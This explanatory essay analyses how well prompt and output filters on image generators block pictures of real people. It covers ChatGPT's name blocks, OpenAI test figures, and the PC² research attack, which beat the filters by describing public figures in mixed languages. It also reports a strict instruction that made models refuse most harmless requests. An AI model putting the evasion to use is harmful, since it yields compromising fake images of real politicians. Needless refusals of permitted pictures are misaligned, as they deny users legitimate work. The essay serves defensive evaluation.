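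In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not output the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how it would begin to answer a question about the name, then delete its text and display an error message. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five other names that caused the same failure: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

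The deletion partway through an answer suggests that the system was matching strings in ChatGPT's output. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports that the error also occurred when a prompt led ChatGPT to the name without spelling it out normally. OpenAI's explanation fits this too. The company first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy, and later that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses". By then it had fixed the problem for "David Mayer", but the other five names still triggered the error, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

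OpenAI did not explain why it had blocked the other names. Some of the people had complained about false statements. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had said Hood, an Australian mayor, was guilty in a bribery case, though his lawyers said he had reported the bribes. Techdirt's editor recalled that a reader had noticed the block on Hood's name about a month after Hood threatened to sue. Turley, a law professor, had objected to an invented accusation of sexual harassment. Scorza, an Italian privacy expert, had written about using the GDPR to have his data deleted. Zittrain, also a law professor, said he had not asked for a block.

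It made sense to check the output for this kind of error. If someone asks which officials took bribes and the model wrongly names Hood, a prompt filter can't catch the name because the user never typed it. But string matching blocked true statements along with false ones, and it could not have caught a false accusation that identified a person only by the office they held. Techdirt called the approach unsustainable and said it would not scale.

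The filter also blocked everyone who shared a listed name. Some users thought "David Mayer" referred to David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family, but ChatGPT would discuss him as "David de Rothschild". Others suggested a theatre historian with the same name, though OpenAI never confirmed whom, if anyone, the entry was meant to protect. The historian had already had trouble with name matching. According to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the historian's name as an alias, and the confusion disrupted the historian's travel, payments and academic correspondence until he died in 2023.

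## How much prompt and output filters stop together

If a provider filters both the request and the finished picture, a forbidden picture reaches the user only when both filters miss it. The filters' separate miss rates aren't enough to calculate how often that happens, because it also depends on whether they miss the same requests.

### DALL·E 3 in 2023

In October 2023, OpenAI published two tests of the safeguards it had added to DALL·E 3 after the early trial. In the first, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts requesting public figures. A classifier found the images that contained faces, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images identified the people, and human reviewers checked the identifications. Public figures appeared in 2.5 per cent of the early system's images and in none made with the added safeguards.

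These percentages count only the images that the system generated, so they exclude refused prompts. A result of zero also does not rule out occasional failures. If all 500 prompts had produced an image and the true rate were 0.6 per cent, a test would still find no public figures about one time in twenty. If the system had refused half the prompts, a test would be equally likely to find none at a true rate of 1.2 per cent.

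For the second test, OpenAI used 500 prompts from the early trial that it had already found likely to produce public figures. Many of them asked for a public figure less explicitly than the prompts GPT-4 wrote.

| Outcome | Share of prompts (per cent) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8 |
| The image component refused | 29.0 |
| Image without a public figure | 36.5 |
| Image with a public figure | 0.7 |

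The last row represents only three or four prompts. ChatGPT let 66.2 per cent of the prompts through, and the image component stopped 44 per cent of those. That component included the output classifier, but OpenAI did not report how many of the refusals came from it. OpenAI also did not report how many of the refused prompts would have produced a public figure, so some refusals may have been unnecessary.

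### A test with political scenes

Researchers gave later OpenAI models a harder test with *PC²*, an attack system they developed. They wrote 240 English prompts, each placing one of 36 public figures in a compromising political scene. In 121 prompts the figure appeared with a controversial object or made a controversial gesture, and in the other 119 the picture contained a political slogan. In November 2025 they sent the prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 through ChatGPT's website. All three models used the same image generator.

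All three refused every prompt in its plain form. PC² then replaced names and sensitive terms with descriptions spread over several languages. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent.

| Model | All prompts | Objects and gestures | Slogans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 87.6 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5 | 68.3 | 86.0 | 50.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 76.3 | 73.6 | 79.0 |

These systems' filters would have scored perfectly in a test that used only plain prompts. GPT-5 resisted attacks best overall, but only because it stopped half of the slogans. It was not the newest model tested.

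The researchers first tried descriptions in one language. A vague description got past the filters but produced a stranger's likeness, and a detailed one led to a refusal, much as the argument about identification and concealment predicts. When the description used several languages, the generator could still identify the person, but the filters apparently could not combine the clues. This means the filters and the generator either had different information or did not use it equally well.

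By November 2025 OpenAI no longer banned every picture of a public figure, so these prompts tested whether a filter could both identify the politician and assess what the scene implied. The results are for systems that have since changed, as GPT-5 was no longer available when the researchers completed the paper and OpenAI had already replaced the image generator. The researchers reported the weakness to OpenAI in December 2025.

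### What each defence caught

The researchers' prompt defence translates the whole request into the language most relevant to the people and objects in it. This cut the attack success rate to 18.3 per cent on GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and to 14.2 per cent on GPT-5. Translation puts the clues back into one language but doesn't restore the names, so the filters still have to identify people from descriptions.

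An earlier version of the paper also tested a strict instruction, placed at the start of the conversation, not to make realistic images of real people if the request involved extremist symbols, invented actions or harm to someone's reputation. No attack succeeded, but the models also refused most harmless requests, such as those for pictures of politicians holding their own countries' flags. Of 36 harmless requests, GPT-4o refused all 36, GPT-5.1 refused 32 and GPT-5 refused 22. The instruction is therefore of little use to a service that wants to allow such pictures.

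*PC²* tested four output filters on 207 pictures that the attack had produced, the same number as its successes on GPT-4o, and 207 harmless pictures of political figures. Three were classifiers built to detect sexual or similar content. The fourth, LlavaGuard, is a vision-language model that judges a picture against a written policy, so the researchers could add a rule about political figures without retraining it.

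| Output filter | Forbidden pictures caught (per cent) | Harmless pictures blocked (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Marqo-NSFW and Falconsai | Under 15 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | About 15 | 1 |
| LlavaGuard, standard policy | 15.9 | 0 |
| LlavaGuard, political policy | 47.8 | 0.5 |

With its standard policy, LlavaGuard caught 33 of the 207 pictures, usually because of a visible symbol or text. It once described a politician making an extremist salute as a person waving. The political policy raised the total to 99 and wrongly blocked only one harmless picture. Because so few harmless pictures were tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 2.7 per cent.

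Even with the better policy, LlavaGuard missed 108 pictures, often because it did not recognise the person. It described heads of state as "a man in a suit", so it could not apply a rule about public figures to them. A face matcher with the 36 figures in its gallery might have supplied the names, but the researchers did not test one.

Other misses occurred because LlavaGuard tended to classify non-English text in the picture as harmless. It also classified slogans about disputed territory as statements of fact, because it could not determine whether the politician really held the view on the placard. A face matcher would not help determine this. The filter would need information about the politician's position, or the provider would need a simpler rule, such as one against putting any invented slogan in a real politician's hands.

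### Combining the two defences

Of the 240 disguised prompts, 44 still worked after translation. The researchers generated a picture from each and checked the pictures with LlavaGuard, using the political policy. LlavaGuard stopped 16, leaving 28. The table compares this result with each defence alone, using the GPT-4o figures.

| Added defence | Forbidden pictures remaining | Share of 240 prompts (per cent) |
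|---|---|---|
| None | 207 | 86.3 |
| Output filter | 108 | 45.0 |
| Prompt translation | 44 | 18.3 |
| Both | 28 | 11.7 |

The output filter blocked over a third of the attacks that the prompt defence missed. The researchers report that the two defences together blocked 88.3 per cent of attacks, but that figure includes 33 prompts that had already failed on GPT-4o without any defence.

The two defences failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. LlavaGuard missed 108 of the original 207 pictures, or 52.2 per cent. At that rate, it would have missed about 23 of the 44 (44 × 0.522), but it missed 28, or 64 per cent.

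That difference is only five pictures. If LlavaGuard's true catch rate on such pictures were 48 per cent, it would still catch 16 or fewer out of 44 about one time in twelve. Catching 16 is compatible with any true rate from about 24 to 51 per cent. With so few pictures, the experiment is only weak evidence that the defences share some weaknesses.

### Why filters fail together

A prompt filter and an output filter can miss the same requests even if neither affects the other. Suppose Tobin Quell wears his helmet in the first lighthouse film but loses it in the sequel, which came out after the provider trained both filters. Each filter misses 10 per cent of forbidden requests based on the first film and 50 per cent of those based on the sequel. If half the requests come from each film, each filter misses 30 per cent overall.

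Multiplying the averages gives 0.3 × 0.3, so one would expect 9 per cent of the requests to get past both filters. But if the failures are independent within each film, the correct figure is

½ × (0.1 × 0.1) + ½ × (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.13

or 13 per cent. The extra failures come from the sequel, which both filters handle badly. At the extreme, if both filters missed exactly the same requests, 30 per cent would get through and the second filter would add nothing.

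Language may have been a shared weakness in the PC² experiment. Mixing languages kept the prompt filters from connecting the clues, and LlavaGuard tended to pass pictures with non-English text. Two filters built from the same language model could share many more gaps. A face matcher wouldn't share a prompt filter's weakness with language, because its result doesn't depend on the language of the request. Both would still miss a person the provider had left off both lists.

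The 11.7 per cent figure is also for one attempt per user. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.883^10, or 71 per cent. Real attempts are less independent, since a prompt that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. But users can also learn from a refusal, and the researchers did not adapt their attack to the new defences. A provider can limit both repeated attempts and learning from refusals by counting refusals and suspending persistent accounts.

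### A larger test of both layers

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a bigger sample, though it covers all of the company's content rules. OpenAI used 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images and had an automated grader judge each result ten times. OpenAI scored both filters on the same rule-breaking images, so the results show where their failures overlap.

OpenAI tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about the request before it generates an image. The thinking mode produced few forbidden images, so OpenAI reran the prompts until it had 6,944 results.

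| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Expected to be missed by both if independent | 20 | 56 |

In standard mode, the image check missed 17 per cent of the images whose prompts the prompt check had also missed, and 11 per cent of the rest. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. In thinking mode the figures were 24 and 22 per cent, so the two checks' failures were close to independent. Shared failures therefore seem to have been a modest problem for this pair of filters, at least on prompts like these.

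The prompt check was weaker than the image check but still useful. In standard mode, it caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed, while the image check caught 129 that the prompt check missed.

The share of all images that broke the rules and escaped both filters was almost the same in each mode, at 0.9 per cent in standard mode and 0.8 per cent in thinking mode. The filters missed a larger share of the forbidden images in thinking mode, 12.5 per cent compared with 3.9 per cent, but that mode produced far fewer of them. OpenAI trained it to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture, and only 6.7 per cent of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0 per cent in standard mode. The requests that still produced a forbidden image in thinking mode were probably better disguised, which would also make them harder for the filters to catch.

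### ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI kept the same basic layers for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI also says it analyses uploaded pictures together with the accompanying text. This matters for identity because a picture and a prompt that each look innocent can combine into a harmful request, such as a portrait of a neighbour with the words "put this person in a prison cell".

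OpenAI tested two versions of the new model, Sunburst and Flare, with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. The table gives the outcomes as percentages.

| Model | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4 | 19.2 | 1.41 |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 75.2 | 23.1 | 1.64 |

Sunburst showed a third fewer unsafe images than its predecessor, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts and counts only the prompts where one system failed and the other succeeded. If the systems are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the one that failed on each of these prompts, as in a coin toss. Suppose only the old system failed on 30 prompts and only the new one failed on 18. Tossing a coin 48 times gives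 a split at least that uneven about 11 per cent of the time, above the usual 5 per cent limit for significance.

The rise in safe images and the fall in blocked ones were significant for both versions. The clearest improvement is therefore that the new models more often drew something harmless when given a bad prompt, so the filters had less to block.

The older model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, let through 1.64 per cent in the September test but 0.8 to 0.9 per cent in the April one. The prompts, the grading or the safeguards evidently differed between the two, so only results from the same test can show whether one model is safer than another.

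Neither test gives a separate figure for identity. In the September results, the rate in the "political" category was 0.35 per cent for Sunburst and 1.06 per cent for the older model. Those percentages would fit one image and three images from about 280 prompts. OpenAI put fabricated or compromising depictions of real people in a category called "Other", along with religious satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards and several other things.

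For Sunburst, the failure rate in "Other" was 1.64 per cent. If a tenth of the prompts in that category concerned real people, any failure rate for those prompts from zero to 16.4 per cent would be consistent with the published figure. OpenAI also gives no false positive rate for either release, so it is unclear how many permitted pictures of real people the filters block.

### Google's models and plain requests

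Google's documents contain less to compare. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers the generator Nano Banana Pro, mentions safety filters and tests by specialist teams that tried to defeat them. It gives detailed scores for picture quality but no rate of blocked or missed images. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the card for a later model, also gives no such rate. Both cards list six kinds of harmful content that Google's policies aim to prevent. None is specifically about likeness, although harassment could cover some cases.

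For video, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* refers to "advanced production filters". It also reports that the model can change what people in a video say, and that Google is restricting this ability while it studies how to offer it safely. Withholding a feature blocks legitimate uses too, but users can't get around it by disguising their wording, as they might with a filter.

Outside tests suggest that Nano Banana Pro had few effective limits on pictures of public figures when Google launched it in November 2025. When *PC²* tested its 240 prompts on the model in plain form, 76.7 per cent succeeded. Disguising the prompts raised the rate only to 85.4 per cent. The disguise made no difference for slogans, where 87.4 per cent of the plain prompts already worked.

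Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) reached a similar result in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, written for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. They asked Nano Banana Pro to illustrate 30 false claims that were circulating at the time, and it produced a convincing image for every one at the first attempt. Nine of the prompts involved public figures. With only nine prompts, the true success rate could be as low as about 70 per cent, but a filter that worked even moderately well would have stopped some of them. In one case the generator added a real news presenter whom the prompt had not named.

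Chomnalez and Rubinson found no published rule against depicting public figures with Nano Banana Pro, so not all of these pictures show a filter failing. Google's general policy does forbid misleading claims meant to deceive, and a fake news broadcast could easily break that policy if someone passed it off as real.

A low attack success rate can make filters look more effective than they are if the generator can't draw the people in the test. The PC² researchers found that Midjourney did not support 17 of their 36 public figures, and that Google's earlier Nano Banana did not support 14. The GPT systems and Nano Banana Pro supported all 36. If the prompts were spread evenly over the figures, an attack that got past every filter on Midjourney could succeed at most 19 times in 36, or 53 per cent of the time. Someone comparing it with ChatGPT might credit Midjourney's filters with stopping pictures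 that its generator could not make. To avoid this, a tester can first request a harmless portrait of each person and count only those whom every system can draw.
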